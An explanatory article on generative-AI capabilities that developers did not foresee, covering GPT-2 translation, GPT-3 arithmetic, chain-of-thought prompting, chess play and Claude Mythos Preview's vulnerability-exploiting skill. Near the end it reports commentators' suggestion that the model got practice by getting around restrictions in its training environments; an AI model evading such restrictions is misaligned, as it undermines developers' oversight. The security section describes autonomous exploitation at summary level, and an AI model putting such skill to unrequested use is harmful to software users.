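# Capabilities of generative AI that its developers did not anticipate

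## When is an AI capability unanticipated?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video after learning from very large collections of such material. Sometimes they can do things that their developers neither built in nor predicted. An early example is GPT-2, a text model that the American company OpenAI introduced in 2019. Its developers had removed non-English web pages from the data it learned from, but it could still translate French into English, clumsily but better than several systems built for translation. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues called the result "surprising to us".

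It is not clear that translation was an unanticipated capability of GPT-2. In the paper that introduced the model, its developers speculated that a sufficiently capable language model would begin to learn the tasks it met in ordinary text, and translation is one such task. They were surprised that GPT-2 could translate after training on so little French. People use "unanticipated" to mean several different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model acquires its skills.

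### How a model comes by its skills

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) contrasts conventional software, which follows rules that programmers write, with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's large language models (LLMs). Anyone can trace a rule-based program step by step and check each value along the way. Instead of written rules, a neural network has layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, weighs them, adds them up and passes on a result. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine what the network does, and a large model has billions of them. They start out as random numbers, which training then adjusts, so nobody sets them by hand.

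Training has two main stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of its data. For a text model that piece is a token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. The model takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that did come next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the right token would have had a higher probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

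p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Pre-training is essentially a long effort to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web documents. Developers of leading models now run pre-training for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

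Post-training then shapes the pre-trained model for use. Developers may fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the work they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

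No one in this process writes a component for translation, arithmetic or summarising articles. The developers choose the data, the training goal and the rewards, and the model tends to acquire whatever skills improve its predictions or raise its score. For example, one English sentence in GPT-2's training data quotes the French remark "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and then gives its meaning in brackets. A model that has learned some French will predict the words in the brackets better than one that has not. But no developer can identify the resulting skills by inspecting the weights. Havlík quotes researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that they know exactly what arithmetic each unit performs but do not understand why it leads to the behaviour they see. Developers therefore find out what a model can do much as everyone else does, by trying it.

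Testing a model well takes skill. To get GPT-2 to translate, Radford and colleagues gave it several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", then a new English sentence followed by an equals sign, instead of simply telling it to translate. They took what the model wrote next as its translation. This technique, called few-shot prompting, shows a model a few worked examples in its input without changing the model. Getting a model to do the most it can, through prompts, tools or further training, is called elicitation. A capability usually means anything the model can do when properly asked or equipped, so a developer who never finds the right request can miss one.

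### Four things the word can mean

In the simplest sense, a capability is unanticipated if nobody designed for it. GPT-3, released in 2020, was much better than GPT-2 at learning from examples in a prompt. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2023) cites a description of this skill as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". But nobody designs the individual skills of a pre-trained model, so nearly all of them meet this definition, including the ones that everyone expected.

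People can imagine other capabilities in advance and are surprised only by how soon they arrive or how strong they are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* records that the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%.

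A model may also have a capability at release that its developer has not found. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives the example of asking a language model to reason step by step, which can improve its performance considerably without any change to the model. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, such late discoveries are common and include limitations and unwanted behaviors as well as skills.

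Finally, users may discover the capability. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes a model that linked images and text. After its release, people noticed that its pictures improved markedly if they added "generated by Unreal Engine", the name of a piece of video-game software, to the request.

The developer also missed the Unreal Engine trick before release, and "missed by the developer" and "found by users" often describe the same event. The two differ when users add something to the model. A customer can fine-tune it on new data, or connect it to a calculator or a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues compare the result to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. The developer's tests may have been accurate for the model on its own. Better testing of that model would not have revealed the new capability, because it belongs to a combination that did not exist at release.

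"Emergent", a word that often appears in the same discussions, is not a substitute for any of these. Rogers and Luccioni count at least four uses of it in research on language models. One is a property that a model shows without explicit training for it, and another, nearly the opposite, is a property that the model learned from its training data. A narrower definition from 2022, an ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, depends on model size and not on whether anyone was surprised.

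### Capabilities and habits

Some unplanned behaviour is a propensity rather than a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits are propensities.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives a formal reason for distinguishing capabilities from propensities. In a standard model from the theory of testing, a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. The paper therefore multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and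 rescales the product to peak at 1. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15, compared with $10 for the certain option and $5 for the 1% chance. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, even though both may be able to calculate these averages.

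Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed an unplanned propensity to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared nearly eighty times as often per response with that personality as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

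OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train this personality. Staff found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. As mentions rose under the Nerdy instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, went back into the fine-tuning data and made the word even more likely.

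OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also gave its coding tool, Codex, a written instruction not to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

None of this gave the models a new skill. Earlier versions could already write the word "goblin", and the only change was how often the models did so unasked. In other cases, tendencies and abilities are harder to tell apart, because a tendency can hide an ability. A model that tends to refuse a certain kind of request will fail a test made up of such requests even if it is able to fulfill them, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests of propensities often mix them up with abilities.

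### Four checks on a claim of surprise

Reports that an AI system has done something unexpected are common, but few specify who did not expect it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, ranks it as the most famous problem in mathematics. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, wrote that the news came as a "huge surprise" to commentators, even after a year of dramatic AI results in mathematics. But Alpöge had used an unreleased model that outside commentators could not try, so their surprise is poor evidence of what Anthropic expected.

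The first question is whether the capability surprised the developer or only outsiders. The developer's surprise counts for more because its staff have seen the training data and the internal tests. Developers are sometimes surprised. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do.

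The next check is whether the skill was in the training data. Rogers and Luccioni point out that a claim of emergence without explicit training can mean either that the model never met material from which it could have learned the skill, or that the material was there and the developers did not know it. Their example is chess. ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking (though often illegal) chess moves, as one should expect given how many chess transcripts are on the web. They knew of no evidence for the first, stronger claim. The question is impossible to settle when companies do not disclose their data, and even for open models, researchers lacked a method for finding training text that resembles a test question without matching it exactly. Krakauer and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, agree that it is "incredibly difficult" to pinpoint which capabilities are surprising,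 and add that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world language contains.

Relevant material in the training data explains how a model could have learned a capability, but it does not show that anyone anticipated it. GPT-2's data contained French phrases with English translations beside them, yet the people who assembled that data were still surprised that the model could translate.

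Developers can also train for a skill indirectly, through goals and rewards more than through data. Nobody at OpenAI asked for goblins, but a reward favoured them, and once staff found that reward, it largely explained the behaviour. The training for the Olympiad was almost direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the systems that reached gold standard as specialised for mathematical problem-solving, so the result belongs with the capabilities that came early, not with those that nobody designed for. Skills close to the intended one are harder to classify. The same report notes that a model that writes working software can also help to write malicious software, and a developer who trained it to program could hardly claim not to know that.

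The last check is whether anyone recorded a prediction beforehand. People's memories of what they expected shift once they know the outcome, and even the GPT-2 team's speculation about learning tasks from text appeared in the same paper as the results, so it is not strictly a forecast. Dated forecasts are better evidence, provided they are read exactly as worded. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize.

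A proof in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, which allowed for any date up to 2040 and shows that experts thought an achievement of this kind more likely than not. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that one week before the announcement forecasters were still predicting 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis. On that evidence, this kind of achievement was foreseeable, but the proof came about nine years earlier than forecast. Forecasts exist only for questions that somebody thought to ask, so a missing forecast may mean that nobody imagined the capability or merely that nobody ran a survey.

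## What did early language models do that nobody had designed them to do?

### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, two years before GPT-2, OpenAI described a model that had learned to tell praise from complaint, although its researchers had trained it only to predict the next character in a text. They trained it for a month on four graphics chips, using 82 million Amazon product reviews, or about 38 billion bytes of text. The model kept a running summary of the text it processed in 4,096 numbers, one for each of its units.

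To test whether those numbers were useful, the researchers took sentences that people had already labelled positive or negative and fitted a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers to predict the label. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, this simple method was right 91.8% of the time, against 90.2% for the previous best system. Earlier systems had learned from 6,920 labelled sentences, but this one needed 11 to match one of them and 232 to match the best.

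The fitting method pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero, and the researchers noticed how few units it kept. One unit carried almost all the information about sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, checking whether that unit's value was above or below a threshold gave the right label 92.3% of the time, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. The unit also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held it at a positive value, the model wrote positive reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, it wrote complaints about broken goods.

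"We were very surprised that our model learned an interpretable feature," the team wrote in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017). The accompanying paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, says the researchers had set out to learn a representation of sentiment without labels and chose Amazon reviews for that purpose. They did not expect a model trained to predict characters to represent sentiment so neatly in one place. Training did not reward sentiment as such, but product reviews consist largely of opinions, which makes the result less surprising. Nobody recorded a forecast beforehand.

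A second model, trained in nearly the same way, also had a single unit that predicted sentiment, with 92.4% accuracy on the IMDB reviews. The skill weakened away from product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, where hospitality and location matter, accuracy barely improved after the first ten or so labelled examples, and the model ended slightly behind a method that only counts short runs of words. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025), a later study of the same neuron, urges caution in reading meaning into single units. Any chat assistant can now judge the tone of a review on request.

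### Translation from a trace of French

GPT-2 applied the same idea, prediction without labels, to a much wider range of text. Its translations are the best-known surprise of the period. The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which compares a machine's output with a human translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also occur in the human version, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. B is a penalty for output that is too short. A perfect match scores 100.

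GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in an automatically compiled dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating French into English. Radford and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's very strong English, since it had to recognise French but not write it. The best system of the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5.

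The translations were poor, but the model had seen very little French. The team then ran a language detector over the training data and found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Researchers who built translation systems without paired texts commonly used about 500 times as much French.

Radford and colleagues reported their surprise, and they had even tried to keep the relevant data out of the training set. They did have a hint, however, from an earlier model that was trained to write Wikipedia articles and had also learned to translate names between languages. They cite that observation as an inspiration for their work.

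In February 2019, OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* that it expected later models to do better at tasks such as translation with more computing power and data. It listed translation without paired texts among the uses it could anticipate. Given a few examples, GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 39.2 from French into English, according to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), above the 35.0 listed there for the best specially trained system. From English into French it was well behind, at 32.6 against 45.6. GPT-3 was larger than its predecessor and had learned from different data, so size alone may not explain the gain.

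GPT-2's summaries also depended on how the prompt was worded. The team added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article, because people on the web write that abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") before a short version. The model then produced something like a summary, though by the standard measures it barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the "TL;DR:", its score fell by 6.4 points. The developers thought of this cue themselves, but in later cases developers did not always find the right one.

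### Sums and short programs

Nobody stumbled on GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, OpenAI's researchers went looking for tasks that call for calculation on the spot. They wrote ten sets of 2,000 problems in plain language, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers. The full model had 175 billion parameters, or weights, against GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Its scores, in per cent, depended heavily on the length of the numbers and on whether the prompt included a few solved examples:

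| Task | No examples | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |

The model's size mattered even more. The second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. Those results gave little reason to expect that the largest version would get three-digit addition right 80% of the time.

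To check whether the model had memorised its answers, the researchers also searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers also suggested that it was calculating rather than looking up answers, since it often forgot to carry a 1. The search covered only sums written with a plus or minus sign or in words. Although it would have missed other formats, such as a column of figures in an invoice, this is better evidence than most claims of this kind have.

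GPT-3's researchers suspected enough to build an arithmetic test, but they published no forecast of the scores, and their paper does not describe the results as a shock. The model's arithmetic is therefore best described as undesigned and only loosely expected. Later systems went far beyond these sums. *Language Model Behavior*, a 2023 survey, still recorded accuracy below 10% on competition mathematics, even after fine-tuning, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad two years later.

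GPT-3 could also write short computer programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) recall in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that in their early experiments it wrote rudimentary Python programs from a docstring, the plain-English description that programmers place at the top of a function. The team, mostly at OpenAI, found this exciting because nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code.

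To build a model that could write programs, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They called the result Codex. They tested it on 164 new problems, which they wrote by hand because solutions to existing ones were already on GitHub, and ran each program it produced to see whether it worked. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

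GPT-3's zero sits oddly beside the programs that had started the project. The likeliest reading is that those programs were easier than the test problems, and that a single attempt is a harsh way to measure an unreliable skill. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts on Codex itself. For each problem they drew n = 200 programs, counted the number c that worked, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

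pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. One problem asked for a function to undo a simple rearrangement of letters, and Codex got it right about once in 200 tries. With c = 1, the formula gives a 0.5% chance of success for a single attempt and 50% for a hundred. Over the whole test, allowing a hundred attempts per problem raised the share of solved problems from 28.8% to 70.2%. A developer who allowed one attempt would therefore have thought the model much less capable than a user who allowed a hundred.

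GPT-3 could program even though nobody had designed it to. Codex was built to write code, and its team had said in advance that a specialised model could excel at it. A version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, and writing software has since become one of the main commercial uses of language models.

### One added sentence

Early large models did badly on problems that take several steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues found that they did much better if the worked examples in the prompt included the reasoning as well as the answers. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, from 17.9% to 58.1%. The usual explanation was that the model learned how to reason from the examples.

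In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt. They mainly tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI was already selling access to. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed the question and reasoning back with a second cue asking for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems.

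The sentence makes a difference, even though the model had not changed, because a language model's output becomes part of the input for the next token. A calculation it writes out one step at a time therefore becomes a series of easier ones. The wording mattered a good deal. On MultiArith, the model scored 57.5% with "Let's think" and 77.3% with "First,", but 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", both close to its score with nothing added.

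The sentence did little for smaller models or for one-step arithmetic, and it slightly lowered the score on one set of common-sense questions. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned from the child's room to the house containing that room and chose "house" instead of the expected answer, the child's room.

Some of the weak starting scores also came from the way the researchers asked for the answer. One task was to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 12.8%, well below chance, but changing the answer cue to "The answer is" raised that to 53.8%. The added sentence still brought a large improvement, to about 90% with either cue, but measuring the gain from 12.8% exaggerates it. The cue made much less difference on the word problems.

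This is the clearest early case of a capability that a model had at release and that outsiders revealed. It is less clear what OpenAI's staff knew. Wei and colleagues had not reported scores without worked examples, so the specialists closest to the subject apparently did not think the comparison worth making. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had suggested a similar prompt in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but tried it only on a simple problem. Kojima and colleagues later tested that prompt on MultiArith, where the model scored 72.2%. They found nothing in OpenAI's published account of the model's fine-tuning to suggest special training for multi-step reasoning, though they note that many details of the training data were not public.

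Developers soon stopped relying on users' wording to get models to reason. They now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, so the added sentence is mostly unnecessary.

### A text model that plays chess

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives rather than taking turns in a conversation as a chat model does. Within days, people online found that it could play chess.

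In *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist and casual chess player, describes connecting a language model to an online chess site. He gave the model the moves so far in standard chess notation, under a heading that named two world-class players, and took the text it produced next as its move. The model beat him. GPT-4, whose answers to a biology exam had astonished Bill Gates, could not get through a game against him without making several illegal moves.

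Elo ratings measure chess strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 76% of the points in their games. *Debunking the Chessboard*, an analysis based on hundreds of games against chess programs, puts gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at around 1750, roughly the level of a solid club player. Other estimates put it at 1800 or 2000.

Reports differ more on how often the model made illegal moves. Carlini saw none in at least a few thousand moves, while the larger analysis found one in 16% of games. If a game lasts 40 moves a side, that is roughly one illegal move in 230, and at that rate Carlini should have seen about a dozen. The different prompts, openings and opponents probably explain the gap. Carlini did see one near miss, when the opponent castled kingside, written "O-O", and the model continued the text with "-O", which changed the move to queenside castling. Adding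 a space after the move fixed the problem.

"You should be very surprised by this," Carlini told his readers, but OpenAI may have been less surprised than they were. The company later disclosed that GPT-4's training data had included chess games, filtered to players rated above 1800. It did not say whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from the same games, but outside commentators inferred that it had, and the model's playing strength, which was close to that threshold, fits their inference. Someone had apparently chosen the games for their quality, so chess at this level was probably not an accident. Users were surprised, but the available evidence does not establish whether OpenAI was.

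The ability to play chess was also easy to miss. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, an earlier post, begins with the many comic videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal moves, then argues that even that model could play when prompted correctly.

Unlike translation, chess did not become an ordinary skill for language models. In November 2024 a blogger who writes as Dynomight tested a range of models against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at its lower settings. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model released more than a year earlier, was competitive. Dynomight came to suspect that the chat format, which turns a game record into a conversation, was hurting the other models' play. The newer GPT-4o already had much of the ability. Willison (2024) reports that careful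 prompting, including three examples of positions and valid replies, brought it almost level with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

### Were the skills simply in the data?

Most of the evidence is against the idea that the models in these cases had simply stored the answers from their training data. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, 3.2% of the eight-word runs in common test sets also occurred in GPT-2's training text, and they judged the benefit to its scores small but consistent. The model Carlini played against did well in positions that had never occurred online. The training data for text-davinci-002 is very unlikely to have included the GSM8K questions from the web, because OpenAI dated that data to June 2021 and GSM8K came out in October of that year.

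OpenAI's researchers also invented tasks that they thought unlikely to occur in ordinary text. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked GPT-3 for the original. It succeeded about 8% of the time without examples and 67% with them. The model seems to have learned the task from the prompt, although the researchers could not rule out that its training data contained something similar. GPT-3 could almost never read a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

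The objection is much stronger if it means that the data contained examples of the skill. Reviews are full of opinions, GPT-2's web pages included French phrases with translations, and chess players post their games. These examples started the learning and also shaped how far each skill reached. *Language Model Behavior* cites research in which models' accuracy at arithmetic closely followed how often the numbers in a problem appear in text, which would not happen if the models had learned the method taught in school. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. The researchers chose addition because they expected a model that did well at it to have learned general rules, but they found that this one had not.

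Carlini tested the same point in chess. The same position can arise from many different sequences of moves, and for an ordinary chess program the route makes no difference. He gave the model chess puzzles together with the moves that had led to them in real games, then gave it the same positions with legal but absurd histories. It solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd histories. The strange moves may have made the record look like a game between weak players, which the model then continued with weak moves, or they may have caused it to track the board incorrectly. On either explanation, its play depended on how closely the game resembled the ones people record.

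In programming, the link between a model's ability and its training data can be measured. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was trained on text that was 8% GitHub code, and it solved 11.4% of the Codex test problems. GPT models of comparable size solved almost none. A version of Codex with 300 million parameters, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, solved 13.2%. Anyone who knew how much code each model was trained on could have predicted their ranking, but the scores would have been much harder to predict.

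## What unplanned capabilities have appeared since 2025?

By 2026, language models that could write software could also find faults in it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not release it to the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into software. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this.

### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

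*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests inside Anthropic. When staff asked it to, the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in every major operating system and every major web browser, and wrote code to exploit them. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that is among the most thoroughly tested software in the world, for 16 years.

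Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, could find vulnerabilities but hardly ever exploit them. When Anthropic's staff asked it to exploit vulnerabilities it had found in one version of the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more cases.

In a broader test, staff ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten projects. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

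These are the developer's own results, and outsiders could check few of them at the time. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Anthropic paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on AISI's expert-level challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete these before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the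 first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The gap in average progress was smaller than this result suggests, with Mythos Preview completing 22 steps and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completing 16.

The simulated network was an easy target in that nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The figures may understate the model's ability, however, because it was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

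According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model and its testing, Anthropic saw early signs of very strong general capabilities during training. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely, and it opened an early version to them on February 24. The leap in security skill appeared in testing. Anthropic then restricted the model to a small group of companies and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before models of similar ability became common. Its safety framework, the published policy that ties safeguards to its models' capabilities, did not require this restriction.

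### How far above the trend?

Language models had been getting better at security work for years. AISI, which has tracked them since 2023, notes that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before Mythos Preview. Some improvement was therefore certain, and only its size could have been surprising.

The most careful estimate is in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead. Part of the disagreement arose because some published comparisons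 used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The April version later completed a second AISI network, which the model had at first failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Nearly all of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding them. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI followed recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them on that scale. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic publicised, although recognising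 a flaw is easier than discovering it.

The experience of curl, a very heavily audited code library, supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more impressed and rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, but it too reported no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that the advance in exploiting vulnerabilities was large and real. It thinks the gain in finding them was mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

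The seven-month lead did not last long. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in the index, up from 78.5% for the company's previous best model in this field, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They argue that a model that gets better at repairing vulnerabilities also gets better at exploiting them. The model could not have memorized these flaws from its training data, because nobody had discovered them yet. However, a model can learn what to look for from the large amount of writing about older flaws on the web.

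Anthropic's figures suggest an unusually large general improvement, as we would expect if general improvement explains the jump. The company combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single score for each model and compares the pace of improvement before and after a chosen point. Depending on that point, the later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, though the error bars for Mythos Preview are wide. Anthropic credits specific advances by its human researchers but does not describe those advances.

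One AI researcher outside the company, who stressed having no inside information, doubted this account and suspected that Mythos Preview was the first model to get serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending computer systems. The task suits that method very well because checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, open-source software offers abundant material to practise on, and a company that already tests its models for security skill has many of the exercises ready. The pattern of gains also seemed to fit this explanation, with the largest in security, substantial ones in programming and smaller ones in most other fields. Larger pre-training runs tend to improve all skills modestly, so on this view an unusually large gain in a single skill usually means that somebody trained for it. Other commentators have suggested that the model got unplanned practice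 by getting around restrictions in its training environments.

None of these critics has direct evidence, and Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. A later model, Claude Opus 5, offers a partial test. Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on security tasks, a stronger statement than the one it made about Mythos Preview, but the model improved at them anyway. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities but stayed well behind it at exploiting them.

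General ability seems to make a model much better at security work, as Anthropic says. But Mythos Preview was furthest above the trend in exploitation, and general ability was not enough for Opus 5 to catch up there. Extra training of some kind, planned or not, could explain the gap, as could other differences between the models, such as their size.

Anthropic's staff found the capability before release. The company says nobody designed for it, and Epoch AI estimates that it came months early. Neither the technical account nor the system card includes a forecast of the model's security skill. The closest thing to a recorded expectation is Anthropic's remark, one month before the announcement, that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The remark described a model Anthropic already had, but the word "currently" suggests that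 the company expected the situation to change.

### A video model that solves mazes

Google's Veo 3 is a less contentious case. Google released it in July 2025 to make short videos from written instructions. That September, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that it could also do a range of tasks that normally require separate computer-vision programs. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which developed Veo, but used the version that any customer could buy. "Zero-shot" means that they gave the model an instruction but no worked examples or further training.

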